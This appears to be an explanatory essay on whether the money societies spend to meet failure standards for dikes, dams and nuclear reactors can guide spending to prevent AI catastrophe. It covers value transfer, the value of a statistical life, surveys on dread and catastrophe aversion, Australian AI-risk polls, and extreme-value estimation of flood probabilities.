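# Does willingness to pay for protection against floods, dam failures and reactor accidents carry over to AI catastrophe?

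## Protection standards as a benchmark for AI spending

A protection standard is the largest yearly probability of failure that a rule allows for a dike, a dam or a nuclear reactor. Rich countries set these probabilities very low, often at one in ten thousand or lower, and pay for higher embankments, bigger spillways, backup cooling and regular inspection to stay below them. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if a society makes this much effort to prevent a flood that might kill hundreds, it should make at least as much to prevent an AI catastrophe. An AI catastrophe here means an event that kills on a mass scale, up to human extinction, and is caused by misuse of AI or loss of human control over it.

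Put in terms of money, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Governments hold dikes, dams and reactors to very low yearly probabilities of failure.
2. Meeting those standards costs a known sum.
3. The sum shows what society will pay to avoid mass death.
4. An AI catastrophe would also be mass death.
5. So society should pay comparably to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Economists call this value transfer, which means using what people pay for one good, or to avoid one risk, to value another. They often use it because new measurements are slow and expensive, and it works better the more alike the two goods or risks are. Whether the figure for a dike or a dam can be applied to AI therefore depends largely on what exactly that figure measures.

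### Willingness to pay and cost per life saved

Willingness to pay is the most that people would give up for a stated reduction in a risk. Suppose someone would pay at most $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Dividing the payment by the size of the cut gives $10 million, which economists call the value of a statistical life. US agencies use about that figure or more. The same sum run backwards tells an agency what a safety measure is worth: with a value of $10 million, a 1-in-10,000 cut in risk is worth $1,000 to each person who gets it. Ten thousand such people would together pay $10 million, and on average one of them would live who would otherwise have died. (Nobody knows which one, hence "statistical". The figure is not what anyone would pay to escape certain death.)

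Cost per life saved differs from the value of a statistical life. It is the price of a measure divided by the number of deaths the measure is expected to avert. FERC (2020), the US regulator of privately owned hydropower dams, uses separate abbreviations in its dam-risk guidelines for the value of a statistical life and the "cost to save a statistical life".

A hypothetical dam has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing each year, and a failure would kill 100 people, so the expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year. A repair lowers the chance to 1 in 100,000 and the expected toll to 0.001 deaths a year, averting about five deaths over fifty years. If the repair costs $50 million, that is about $10 million per life saved, which is just about worth paying if a life is valued at $10 million.

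Premise 3 treats the cost of a repair as evidence of willingness to pay. This is partly right, because a government that knowingly spends $50 million on a repair presumably thinks it is worth at least that much. But suppose the same repair costs $500 million, or $100 million per life saved, and the government still pays. Voters may mind a hundred deaths in one night far more than a hundred separate deaths, and be willing to pay ten times the usual price to prevent them. Or the engineers may have been meeting a standard that nobody had ever compared with its cost. We can't tell from the cost alone which explanation is right.

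### Standards for dikes, dams and reactors

The Dutch rules for dikes took their present form in 2017. The *Wet van 2 november 2016 tot wijziging van de Waterwet* (2016), an act amending the Water Act, starts from a level of protection that keeps a person's chance of dying in a flood to at most 1 in 100,000 a year. The Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection, sets a 2050 deadline for reaching that level everywhere behind the dikes. It also requires more protection where a flood could cause many deaths, heavy economic damage or the loss of vital infrastructure. The standards have since moved to the Environment and Planning Act, a change that PreventionWeb, the United Nations' site on disaster risk, described before it took effect.

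Older Dutch standards used an exceedance probability, the chance that water reaches at least a given level in a given year. This ranged from 1 in 1,250 along the upper Rhine and Meuse to 1 in 10,000 in the crowded west of the country, and a dike had to withstand the corresponding water level. The new standards limit the probability of the flood itself, which includes the chance that a dike gives way, according to the trade news site Dutch Water Sector. The limit for a particular dike is the permitted annual risk of death divided by the share of people living behind the dike whom a flood would kill. If a flood would kill 1% of them, a flood probability of 1 in 1,000 a year gives each person the permitted risk of 1 in 100,000.

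That basic level is only one basis for the standards. According to the handbook of the ENW, the Dutch expert network on flood protection, they are also based on societal risk, the chance of many deaths at once, and on a cost-benefit analysis built around a formula for the most economical dike height. Only the cost-benefit analysis weighs money against losses. Protection is also a recurring expense. *Assessing safety*, by HHNK, the water authority for the region north of Amsterdam, describes a full check of the main flood defences every twelve years, after which the authority reinforces whatever falls short.

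The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) base the tolerated probability of a dam failure on the number of people it would kill. The bureau, a federal agency, owns 360 dams and dikes in the western United States whose failure would do serious harm, and it wrote the guidelines to carry out the Reclamation Safety of Dams Act of 1978. The threshold is 1 in 10,000 a year for a failure that would kill up to 10 people. Above 10 deaths, the threshold falls as the toll rises, which keeps expected deaths at 0.001 a year. It is 1 in 100,000 for 100 deaths and 1 in a million for 1,000, and it stays at 1 in a million for any larger toll.

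Reclamation explains the starting value by comparing it with ordinary mortality. An average US resident had about a 0.9% chance of dying in 2019, some ninety times the threshold, so living below a dam that just meets it adds little to a person's risk. Reclamation argues that the line flattens because, beyond some point, further risk reduction at a given dam stops being economically feasible, and because without a floor, dams already safer than one in a million would compete for funds with far more dangerous ones. Staff can still argue for leaving a dam above the line as it is, or for repairing one below it.

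Reclamation set the threshold but declined to infer premise 3 from it. In the document's section on interpretation, it writes that the guidelines apply to its own dams and mission and are not a broader claim about the risk that society is, or should be, willing to accept.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals for reactors in 1986. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the agency published in 2025, gives both numerical objectives. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. If the background accident risk is 5 in 10,000 a year, for example,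 the first objective allows the plant to add 1 in 2 million a year. The goals have a weaker legal basis than the Dutch act because they are set out in a policy statement, which a separate NRC paper says "was not a regulation". The statement did shape the guidelines that the agency uses to weigh changes to existing plants. In practice, engineers use substitute targets, which EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, lists as 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to the reactor core and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release of radioactive material.

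Two features of the reactor goals matter for the inference: they limit the risk to an individual, and they no longer contain a price. The NRC's own advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective takes no account of how many people are affected, so a plant beside a city faces the same percentage limit as one beside a village. In 1980 the committee had proposed that operators keep spending on safety up to $1 million per delayed cancer death averted and $5 million per early death, with some extra weight for accidents that kill many people at once. It added that the country might be willing to spend more on reactor safety than on many other things. The Commission's trial policy of 1983 set a price of $1,000 for each person-rem averted (a person-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed), but the final statement of 1986 left it out.

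The rules around the goals are changing. Reactor developers have had an optional licensing route since 29 April 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), developers who use it must demonstrate safety with "comprehensive risk metrics" that the NRC accepts. The NRC's August draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), describes ways to develop these metrics.

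In July the agency also proposed new radiation rules. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that they would drop the fifty-year-old duty to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable" but leave the dose limits unchanged. The NRC's chairman denies that this lowers the standard of protection. Even so, the change makes it harder to infer a price from the dose limit, because the duty obliges operators to keep spending after they have met the limit. Without it, spending could fall while the limit stayed the same.

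### Who has drawn the comparison with AI

*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, is the fullest collection of such thresholds made with AI in mind. It credits the idea to Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and lists permitted failure rates for buildings, bridges, dams, Dutch floods, cars, aircraft, rocket launches, reactors, carcinogens and electronics. The United States and Japan permit core damage in a reactor at most once in 10,000 years, while France, Russia, Finland and Canada permit it at most once in 100,000. A failure that would destroy an airliner must occur less than once in a billion flight-hours.

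For an aircraft that flew continuously, a standard of one in a billion per flight-hour works out to about 1 in 114,000 a year, which is roughly the French figure for core damage. That is about 11 times stricter than 1 in 10,000 a year, though it looks 100,000 times stricter before the hourly figure is converted to a yearly one.

The author concludes that many people are too comfortable with probabilities of human extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives, and that society should tolerate considerably less risk from AI than from a collapsing skyscraper. The author also argues that caution matters more than a well-calibrated estimate, and that regulators should not invite AI companies to produce "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". The post labels these views an optional "ideological conclusion". They rest partly on the claim that humanity faces no looming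 threat from which only superintelligence could save it. Someone who expects advanced AI to prevent a great many deaths would reject that claim and want to weigh those lives against the risk.

The post does not give a sum of money. It supports premise 1 and a version of the conclusion about tolerable probabilities, but does not use premises 2 and 3. Other work that draws on older industries mostly borrows their methods. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) cite two proposals from 2025 that adapt risk-management procedures from nuclear power and aviation to the most capable AI systems. They judge that such applications remain comparatively limited.

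"Comparably" in the conclusion can mean at least two things. One is an equal ceiling on probability, as in the LessWrong post. The dam guideline, which Reclamation drew with valleys below reservoirs in mind, gives very different ceilings for extinction depending on which part of its line one extends. If the slope continues to a world population of 8 billion, the tolerated probability of extinction is about 1 in 8 trillion a year. If the floor of 1 in a million applies instead, the ceiling is 8 million times higher and allows 8,000 expected deaths a year.

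The other meaning is an equal price per life. At $10 million per statistical life, a programme that cut every American's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $1,000 to each of about 340 million people, or $340 billion in total. This version sets no limit on acceptable risk. If the cheapest programme that achieves the cut costs more than $340 billion, it is not worth buying by this standard, however high the remaining risk.

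### Differences that might block the transfer

The argument could fail between premise 3 and the conclusion because AI differs from the older hazards in four ways. First, engineers can estimate the probability of the older hazards from water-level records and failure rates for valves and pumps, but there may be no equivalent data for AI. Second, a dike failure floods one region, while an AI catastrophe could leave nobody outside it to help or rebuild. Third, an annual standard suits a hazard that changes little from year to year, but AI systems may change too fast for that, or may pose most of their danger during a single transition. Fourth, nobody creates storms, whereas companies build AI for profit, which raises the question of why the public should pay for protection.

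A fifth is how much safety money can buy. A water authority with another hundred million euros can raise a dike and calculate roughly how much safer the land behind it has become. For AI, people's willingness to pay for a lower chance of catastrophe does not show whether spending another hundred million on safety would lower it, or by how much.

Two of the three benchmarks, dams and reactors, are not natural hazards. People build them for water and electricity, and private companies own many of them. Reclamation describes the danger from its dams as inherent in storing large volumes of water. Even the Dutch flood standards now account for the failure of man-made dikes as well as the height of the sea. A difference between AI and a storm surge may therefore not exist between AI and a reactor, so each of the five differences needs to be checked against floods, dams and reactors separately.

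## How willingness to pay varies with the kind of risk

Value transfer usually involves two similar goods. For example, an official who wants to know what cleaner water in one river is worth to the people nearby borrows the figure from a survey about another river. *Value transfer*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes three ways of doing this, each of which takes more work than the one before.

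### Three ways to transfer a value

The simplest is to copy the figure unchanged. The economist Charles Jones does this for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, Jones argues, spending 5% of national output a year on reducing it could make sense. Nothing in the first step depends on the danger being AI. It would give the same $100,000 for a 1% risk of drowning. (A 1% risk is also far larger than the risks from which economists derive the $10 million, which is a separate difficulty.)

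A more careful analyst adjusts the figure for income, since richer people pay more for safety:

new value = old value × (new income ÷ old income)^e

The exponent e, the income elasticity, measures how strongly willingness to pay rises with income. If e is 1, the figure for a country with half the US income is half the US figure, or $5 million. Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, prefer an elasticity of 0.47, which they take from a review of wage studies. That raises the country's figure to about $7.2 million.

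The third method transfers a whole equation. Suppose a survey finds that willingness to pay equals 3, plus 0.5 times income, minus 0.3 times age, plus 2.2 times years of education. The analyst keeps these coefficients and puts in the new population's income, age and education. The equation could also include features of the risk, such as how new it is or whether people chose to take it, but it can only correct for features that varied in the original study. If every respondent was thinking about road accidents, the analyst can't use their answers to estimate how willingness to pay would differ for a danger that nobody has yet seen.

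Whichever method the analyst picks, the original study has to be sound, the two populations have to be alike (or the analyst has to correct for the differences), and the change in the good being valued has to be similar in both cases. The OECD chapter finds little evidence that real cases meet the conditions for copying a figure unchanged. A transfer from US road or workplace safety to AI largely meets the population condition, because the same Americans would be paying, but protection against AI catastrophe is a very different good from road or workplace safety.

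Researchers can test the accuracy of a transfer by surveying two places, applying the figure from one to the other, and comparing it with the figure measured there. The chapter reports a 2013 review by Kaul and colleagues of more than 1,000 such comparisons, mostly from the United States and Europe. The errors ranged from a few percent to tenfold, and were sometimes larger. The average error was about 40% after the reviewers dropped the extreme cases. A transferred figure of $10 million that is 40% too high should have been $7.1 million, and one that is 40% too low should have been $16.7 million. Transferring an equation was more accurate than transferring a single figure, and transfers between neighbouring places were more accurate than transfers between distant ones.

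A 40% error would matter to a court awarding damages for an oil spill, but much less to a government choosing between spending $1 billion and $300 billion on AI safety. Deciding whom to count can make a bigger difference than the transfer. In a British dispute over water taken from the River Kennet, two counts of the households that valued the river differed by a factor of 75.

Nobody can run the test for AI, because there is no measured willingness to pay to compare the transferred value with. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2021) note in *Guidance to Enhance the Validity and Credibility of Environmental Benefit Transfers* that practitioners lack agreed guidance even for environmental goods, where they have decades of surveys. The best available substitute is to look at risks that people have valued side by side and see how much the cause of death changes what they will pay.

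### Whether the cause of death matters

The closest precedent is terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security wrote a series of costly regulations and had to compare their costs with the deaths they might prevent. It had no value of a statistical life for terrorism, so Robinson and colleagues, whose research the department partly funded, set out to transfer one from other risks.

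They based their estimate on wages. Workers in dangerous jobs tend to earn more than similar workers in safe ones, and the difference shows how much people want to be paid for the extra risk. If people receive an extra $65 a year for an additional 1-in-100,000 annual chance of death, the value of a statistical life is $6.5 million. They recommended this figure, in 2008 dollars. They preferred a wage study because terrorist attacks, like accidents at work, often kill people quickly and at working age.

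But that figure is based on ordinary risks, such as transport accidents, which accounted for 43% of deaths at work. Wage studies could not show whether workers mind some causes of death more than others because, as *Valuing Risk Reductions* points out, they had lumped all workplace deaths together. The only evidence on this had come from surveys.

Robinson and colleagues reviewed fifteen such surveys. Their results include the comparisons below. A ratio of 2 means that people valued preventing a death from the first cause twice as highly as preventing one from the second.

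| Deaths compared | Country and respondents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism and natural disasters | US, 1,108 | about 2 |
| Terrorism and road traffic | US, same survey | about 1 |
| Air travel and taxi travel | Sweden, 996 | 2 |
| Rail accidents and road accidents | UK, 225 | 1.5 |
| Rail accidents or fires, and road accidents | UK, 254 | at most 1.2 |
| Rail accidents and pedestrian accidents | UK, 145 | 8.7 |
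| Cancer and car accidents | US, 1,010 | up to 3 |
| Cancer and car accidents | US, 2,018 | about 1 |
| Nuclear disasters and routine fossil-fuel generation | Japan, 1,513 | 60 |

The first two rows come from a 2009 survey by the economist W. Kip Viscusi. It is the only one of the fifteen about terrorism. Viscusi asked a nationally representative sample to choose between two policies that cost the same. In one series of choices, one policy would prevent deaths from terrorism and the other would prevent a different number of deaths from traffic accidents. Another series compared natural disasters with traffic accidents. By varying the numbers, Viscusi could work out the rate at which people traded one kind of death for another. For example, someone who values preventing 100 disaster deaths the same as preventing 50 traffic deaths gives a disaster death half the weight of a traffic death.

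The answers to Viscusi's survey implied that respondents gave terrorism deaths almost twice as much weight as deaths from natural disasters, and about the same weight as traffic deaths. The answers passed several tests of consistency. However, Viscusi had reminded respondents of the toll of 11 September before asking about terrorism, and Robinson and colleagues doubt that the result would necessarily hold for a wider range of attacks. People who had been through a hurricane gave natural disaster deaths over a third more weight than others did. Nobody has been through an AI catastrophe, so if experience has the same effect there, current answers may understate what people would pay after a near miss.

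Given Viscusi's result, the correction for AI depends on where the borrowed figure comes from. Someone applying a value for preventing flood deaths to terrorists using AI to make a weapon would have reason to double it. Someone starting from a value for preventing traffic deaths would have no reason to change it. US agencies mostly take their figures from job risks, even when they are valuing protection against floods or dam failures, so using a dike or a dam as the benchmark doesn't by itself justify doubling. None of the fifteen surveys included a question about dams.

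The British rows show how imprecise these estimates can be. Three surveys compared rail deaths with deaths on the road or on foot, and got ratios of 1.5, at most 1.2, and 8.7. All three were small, and respondents in each discussed the task in groups before answering alone. In the survey that gave 8.7, some respondents seem to have followed rules of thumb that led to irrational answers.

Robinson and colleagues attribute the sixtyfold premium for nuclear disasters to respondents who ignored how unlikely the accident was, so it probably isn't direct support for paying far more to avoid a feared technology. Suppose a person offers $50 to remove a nuclear risk, whether the chance of death is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The implied value of a life is $500,000 in the first case and $50 million in the second, even though the person feels the same about nuclear power in both. Any survey about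 AI extinction could have the same problem, because most people have no feel for the probability.

Terrorism also differs from traffic in that experts disagree about how likely it is. Economists call this ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probability is right. Three of the surveys tested whether ambiguity affects values. One found that it raised them slightly. A second, on food poisoning, found increases by a factor of 1.3 to 2, though most were not statistically significant. In the third, on the transport of nuclear waste in Nevada, doubling the ambiguity raised the compensation people wanted by about 75%.

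Robinson and colleagues considered dread and ambiguity together, left out the very large ratios, and concluded that the value of a statistical life might be up to twice as high for terrorism as for ordinary risks, or $13 million instead of $6.5 million. They were not confident that the value for terrorism was any higher than $6.5 million, and they asked for more research.

The department often can't predict how much a rule will lower the chance of an attack, so it calculates how large the reduction would have to be to justify the rule's cost. Leaving aside other benefits, doubling the value of preventing a death halves the reduction needed. A rule that costs $650 million a year would have to prevent 100 deaths a year at the lower value and 50 at the higher one. A regulator could do the same calculation for an AI safety rule without knowing the chance of catastrophe.

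AI risk shares the features that might justify a premium for protection against terrorism. The psychologist Paul Slovic, whom Robinson and colleagues cite, found in 1987 that people want more regulation of risks they dread and can't control, and of risks that seem new or hard to observe. Loss of control over AI fits that description about as well as any risk could. Reactor accidents also fit much of it, and floods fit less, so a premium for dread distinguishes AI catastrophe more clearly from floods than from reactor accidents.

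The premium might also not appear at all. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes, who ran the first of the British rail surveys, found that people placed little extra value on preventing large accidents. They suggested that people dislike ambiguous risks but also doubt that any programme can prevent rare disasters, and that these may cancel out. Someone who dreads an AI catastrophe could still offer little for a safety programme they expect to fail.

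### One accident with many deaths

People might pay extra to avoid an AI catastrophe both because they dread it and because the deaths would occur together. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) isolate the effect of deaths occurring together by comparing risks with the same average toll. A 1% chance of 100 deaths and the certainty of one death both average one death, but the first is more catastrophic because its possible tolls are more spread out. A person who prefers the certain single death is catastrophe averse, one who prefers the gamble is catastrophe accepting, and one who doesn't mind either way is catastrophe neutral.

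Intuition can favor either separating people's risks of death or having them share the same risk. The US president and vice president don't fly together, so that one crash can't kill both. Yet the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that a family of four should take the same plane if they know that one of four available planes is defective. Each member's chance of survival is the same either way, but flying together nearly removes the chance that some will survive to mourn the others.

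Surveys mostly find that people prefer a small chance of many deaths to a larger chance of fewer. Of the nineteen results that Rheinberger and Treich list, thirteen show this preference, three show the opposite and three are mixed. In a 1983 study, Baruch Fischhoff varied the probability and the number of deaths, which ranged from 100 to 100,000. In every version, at least 70% of respondents chose the gamble over the certain loss.

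Rewording the options can reverse people's choice, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 with a disease expected to kill 600 people. They offered one group a choice between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. They described the same programmes to a second group by how many people would die, which was 400 for certain or a two-thirds chance of 600. In that group 78% chose the gamble, so neither result obviously shows what people truly prefer.

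The evidence for a premium is thinner, and one of its three results is the Japanese nuclear survey that Robinson and colleagues set aside. The better case for a premium is an argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who imagined three environmental problems that each cause 200 deaths on average: a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, a 50% chance of 400 deaths, and 200 deaths for certain. Sunstein would deal with the first problem before the others, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people, but feared that in practice people might deal with it last, because they tend to neglect unlikely disasters.

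Rheinberger and Treich count Sunstein's own survey, which used death tolls of up to 200 million, among the thirteen catastrophe-accepting results. So an advocate of extra spending on AI risk can appeal to Sunstein's argument about how bad the loss would be, but can't easily claim that the public's answers support it. Those answers are weak evidence either way. Most of the surveys involved fewer than 1,000 potential deaths. They also asked people to choose for society as a planner would, which few have ever done, and usually told them to ignore the cost.

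Existing standards differ, as the surveys do. The Bureau of Reclamation's dam guideline is catastrophe neutral between 10 and 1,000 deaths. Above 1,000 it becomes catastrophe accepting, because it allows a failure that would kill 10,000 people to add ten times as many expected deaths a year as one that would kill 1,000. The US reactor goals also give no extra weight to mass death, but the Dutch flood standards do take it into account. The Dutch standards therefore give more support than the US ones to the argument that society already pays extra to avoid mass death.

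### Asking people about AI directly

Researchers can ask people about AI directly instead of borrowing a value from floods or terrorism. The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) did this with 933 Australians. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to 26 November 2025. The psychologist Michael Noetel published the main results two months later.

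In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a fifty-year delay. Half would refuse to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for an end to climate change and twenty more years of life.

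These are large majorities for caution, but they don't measure willingness to pay, because respondents didn't have to give up anything to want AI to be as safe as flying. It is also unclear what that standard would require, since AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. Noetel gives the risk of death in commercial aviation as 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year, and puts the risk that expert forecasters see in AI at 4,000 times the aviation figure or more. Multiplying 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 a year, which roughly matches Noetel's image of five airliners crashing every day. This comparison converts a small chance of an enormous disaster into a steady yearly toll, so it assumes catastrophe neutrality.

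Support for the ten-year delay comes closer to measuring willingness to pay, because a delay has a cost. At the usual $10 million per statistical life, cutting a person's risk of death by 4.5 percentage points is worth $450,000. (This assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone and that the $10 million figure holds for a very large risk.) Someone who thinks ten years without advanced AI would cost them less than $450,000 could therefore accept the delay while placing an ordinary value on life. If they think it would cost them $20,000, accepting it shows only that they value a statistical life at $444,000 or more, a minimum far below the usual figure. The 80% support is therefore compatible with a premium on AI deaths but doesn't demonstrate one.

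Half the sample refused the 1% risk, which is more striking. For someone with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of losing them shortens expected life by 0.4 years, and the offer was twenty extra years, about fifty times as much. Those who refused may have been thinking of their children, or of everyone else. They may have thought that nobody has the right to impose such a risk, which is an objection about consent more than about the terms of the offer. They may also have disbelieved the promise, since only 23% of the sample trusted technology companies to make AI safe. Or they may not have compared the numbers.

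There are general reasons to suspect the last. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022) observe in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* that answers in many surveys barely change when the size of the risk does. They suggest that the risks may be too small to mean much to people. SARA has an advantage here, since 5% is easier to picture than 1 in 100,000. A survey could test for the problem by offering one group a cut from 5% to 0.5% and another a cut from 5% to 4%, for the same delay. If support is equally high in both groups, it expresses concern about AI and can't be used to estimate willingness to pay.

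Respondents may also not have believed the 5%. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), only 25% of 3,543 Australians said that AI poses a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years. A catastrophe needn't mean extinction, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a Swedish survey in Robinson and colleagues' review found that some people disregard the risk the researcher states and answer according to the one they believe in. Someone who thinks the danger is near zero and still accepts a ten-year delay may simply not want the technology very much.

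The value people place on avoiding a flood death can depend on which other harms a survey mentions, even when the survey explains the risk carefully. In *Scale, Scope and Cognition*, Bočkarjova, Rietveld and Verhoef (2012) surveyed 836 people living in flood-prone parts of the Netherlands. They told each person the chance of dying in a flood where they lived, showed it on a grid, and compared it with the chance of death by lightning. They then asked people to choose between options that differed in safety and cost. The value of avoiding a death changed depending on whether the options also listed injury and evacuation. The researchers suspected that people who saw only the risk of death were including the flood's other harms in their valuation. The effect was strongest among people over 65 and those without a college education.

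A respondent who sees the word "catastrophe" in an AI survey may be thinking about lost jobs or about machines making decisions for people, as well as about death. An analyst who treats the answer as willingness to pay to avoid deaths alone, and then adds a sum for lost jobs, would count some of the harm twice.

Other polls point in the same direction as SARA. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 1,007 likely US voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative in a series of forced choices, but the poll doesn't measure how much tax they would pay for those standards. Support expressed in a survey may also be weakly held. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) found that only 9% of Australians had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues,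 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action.

### The size of the adjustment

The surveys of other risks give the only usable multiplier, which is between one and two. If preventing a death in an ordinary accident is worth $10 million, dread and ambiguity could raise the value of preventing an AI death to perhaps $20 million. For a programme that cuts every American's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the justified spending would rise from $340 billion to at most $680 billion. A value measured for natural floods might need doubling just to match the value of preventing a traffic death, while one measured for reactor accidents might need no increase because it would already include much of the dread.

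Most people in the surveys would not pay more per death prevented when many people would die at once, so there is no reliable premium to add for mass death. Sunstein may be right that they should pay more, but the argument for that has to rest on what a global catastrophe would destroy, not on what people pay to avoid ordinary accidents. Even doubling willingness to pay would matter less than the disagreement about probability, since the forecasts that Noetel cites range from 2% to 12% by 2100, a factor of six.

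## How the chances of floods, dam failures and reactor accidents are estimated

Nobody has 10,000 years of water levels, or a reactor that has run for 10,000 years, so engineers estimate the chances of rare events by extrapolating from short records or by calculation. Their estimates can be wrong by far more than a factor of six. A dike standard of 1 in 10,000 a year therefore sounds more exact than forecasts of AI catastrophe that differ by a factor of six, but may not be.

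### Extending a short flood record

After the North Sea flood of 1953, the Dutch government commissioned a study of how strong its coastal defences should be. The mathematician David van Dantzig, who published the analysis in 1956, had 49 years of records of each year's highest water level. He plotted how often the sea had exceeded each height, on a scale where each step means ten times rarer. The points lay close to a straight line, so he extended it to heights beyond the record. On such a line, if an extra 70 cm makes a flood ten times rarer, an extra 140 cm makes it a hundred times rarer. Oddo, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections*, rework this analysis and note that van Dantzig already thought the straight line a poor assumption for very rare surges.

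The record was bound to be too short. The chance that 100 years of data include at least one 1-in-10,000-year flood is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the engineer has to estimate the height of a flood that nobody has measured. (The lucky 1% is no better, because there the flood looks like something that happens once a century.)

Engineers now usually replace the straight line with a family of curves, the generalised extreme-value distribution. There is a mathematical reason for this choice: if water levels are independent and all come from the same distribution, their yearly maxima tend towards a curve of this family. Oddo and colleagues fitted one to a 137-year Dutch record. They subtracted each year's average sea level, took the highest remaining value of each year, and looked for the curve that made those values most probable. The formula is

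F(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

where F(x) is the chance that a year's highest water stays at or below x. The location μ is roughly the level of an ordinary year's maximum, the scale σ measures how much the maxima vary, and the shape ξ controls how fast the rarest levels climb. Solving for x gives the level that the sea exceeds with yearly probability p:

x = μ + (σ/ξ) × {[−ln(1 − p)]^(−ξ) − 1}

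When the shape parameter is zero, the levels of rare floods follow van Dantzig's straight line. If it is positive, the levels rise faster than the line, and if it is negative, they approach an upper limit. The table shows the results for a hypothetical gauge with μ = 2 m and σ = 0.3 m.

| Shape ξ | 1-in-100 level | 1-in-10,000 level | Yearly chance of exceeding 4.76 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 3.23 m | 4.21 m | 1 in 230,000 |
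| 0 | 3.38 m | 4.76 m | 1 in 10,000 |
| +0.05 | 3.55 m | 5.51 m | 1 in 2,000 |

The three curves differ by only 32 cm at the 1-in-100 level, so they are hard to distinguish with a century of data. At the 1-in-10,000 level they differ by 1.3 m. A town that assumes a shape of zero and builds a dike 4.76 m high may have five times the risk it intended, or less than a twentieth of it. Expected deaths from overtopping and the benefit of building higher vary by the same factors.

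That range of shapes is realistic. *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022) puts the shape at Sheerness, on the Thames estuary, at 0.008, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.039 to 0.054. This estimate uses outside information about which shapes are plausible as well as the gauge data. Adding that information narrowed the 95% interval for the 10,000-year water level by 2.5 m, so the interval from the gauge data alone must have been more than 2.5 m wide.

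Researchers can also use more of the gauge's readings. *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016) uses readings from Lowestoft, on the east coast of England, for 1964 to 2014. Including the 33 highest values of each year instead of only the highest shrank a 95% interval for a rare water level by almost four-fifths. *Allowances for evolving coastal flood risk under uncertain local sea-level rise* (2015) similarly counts every event above a threshold, provided the events are at least a day apart. Both methods assume that ordinary high waters and disastrous ones have the same kind of cause. If the worst floods come from some rarer type of storm, data on thousands of ordinary high waters are little help in estimating the chance of those floods.

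Physical models help mainly where there are no gauges. *NORA-Surge* (2023) reconstructs storm surges in the North, Norwegian and Barents Seas from 1979 to 2022. Its 43 years is too short a record to show extreme levels directly, so the paper fits the same extreme-value distribution to the model's output.

Old flood deposits lengthen the record instead. In the year 869 a tsunami left sediment on the Sendai plain in Japan. A record that goes back 1,100 years has about a 10% chance of containing a 1-in-10,000-year event, ten times the chance for a century of gauge readings. Sediment is a much cruder measurement than a gauge reading, however, and it survives only in some places. (All these methods also need the statistics of floods to stay the same, which climate change makes doubtful.)

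### The probable maximum flood

Dam engineers long avoided this extrapolation by designing for a worst case. For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed high-hazard dams and nuclear plants to withstand the "probable maximum precipitation". The US weather agency NOAA defined this as the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given place, storm area, duration and time of year. The probable maximum flood is largely the flood that this rain would produce at the dam.

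To estimate the rainfall, specialists start with a catalogue of extreme storms and select those that could have struck the river basin. They treat each storm as if it had happened there and increase its rainfall in proportion to the most moisture the air could have held. For example, if a storm dropped 500 mm from air containing 50 mm of water, and the air could have contained 65 mm, they multiply the rainfall by 1.3 to get 650 mm. In mountains they also correct for the terrain.

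None of these steps produces a probability. If the result really is a physical limit, no storm can exceed it, so there is no need to estimate how often one does. In *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper limit. It noted that real storms have exceeded some of the estimates, and it found little support for the moisture correction.

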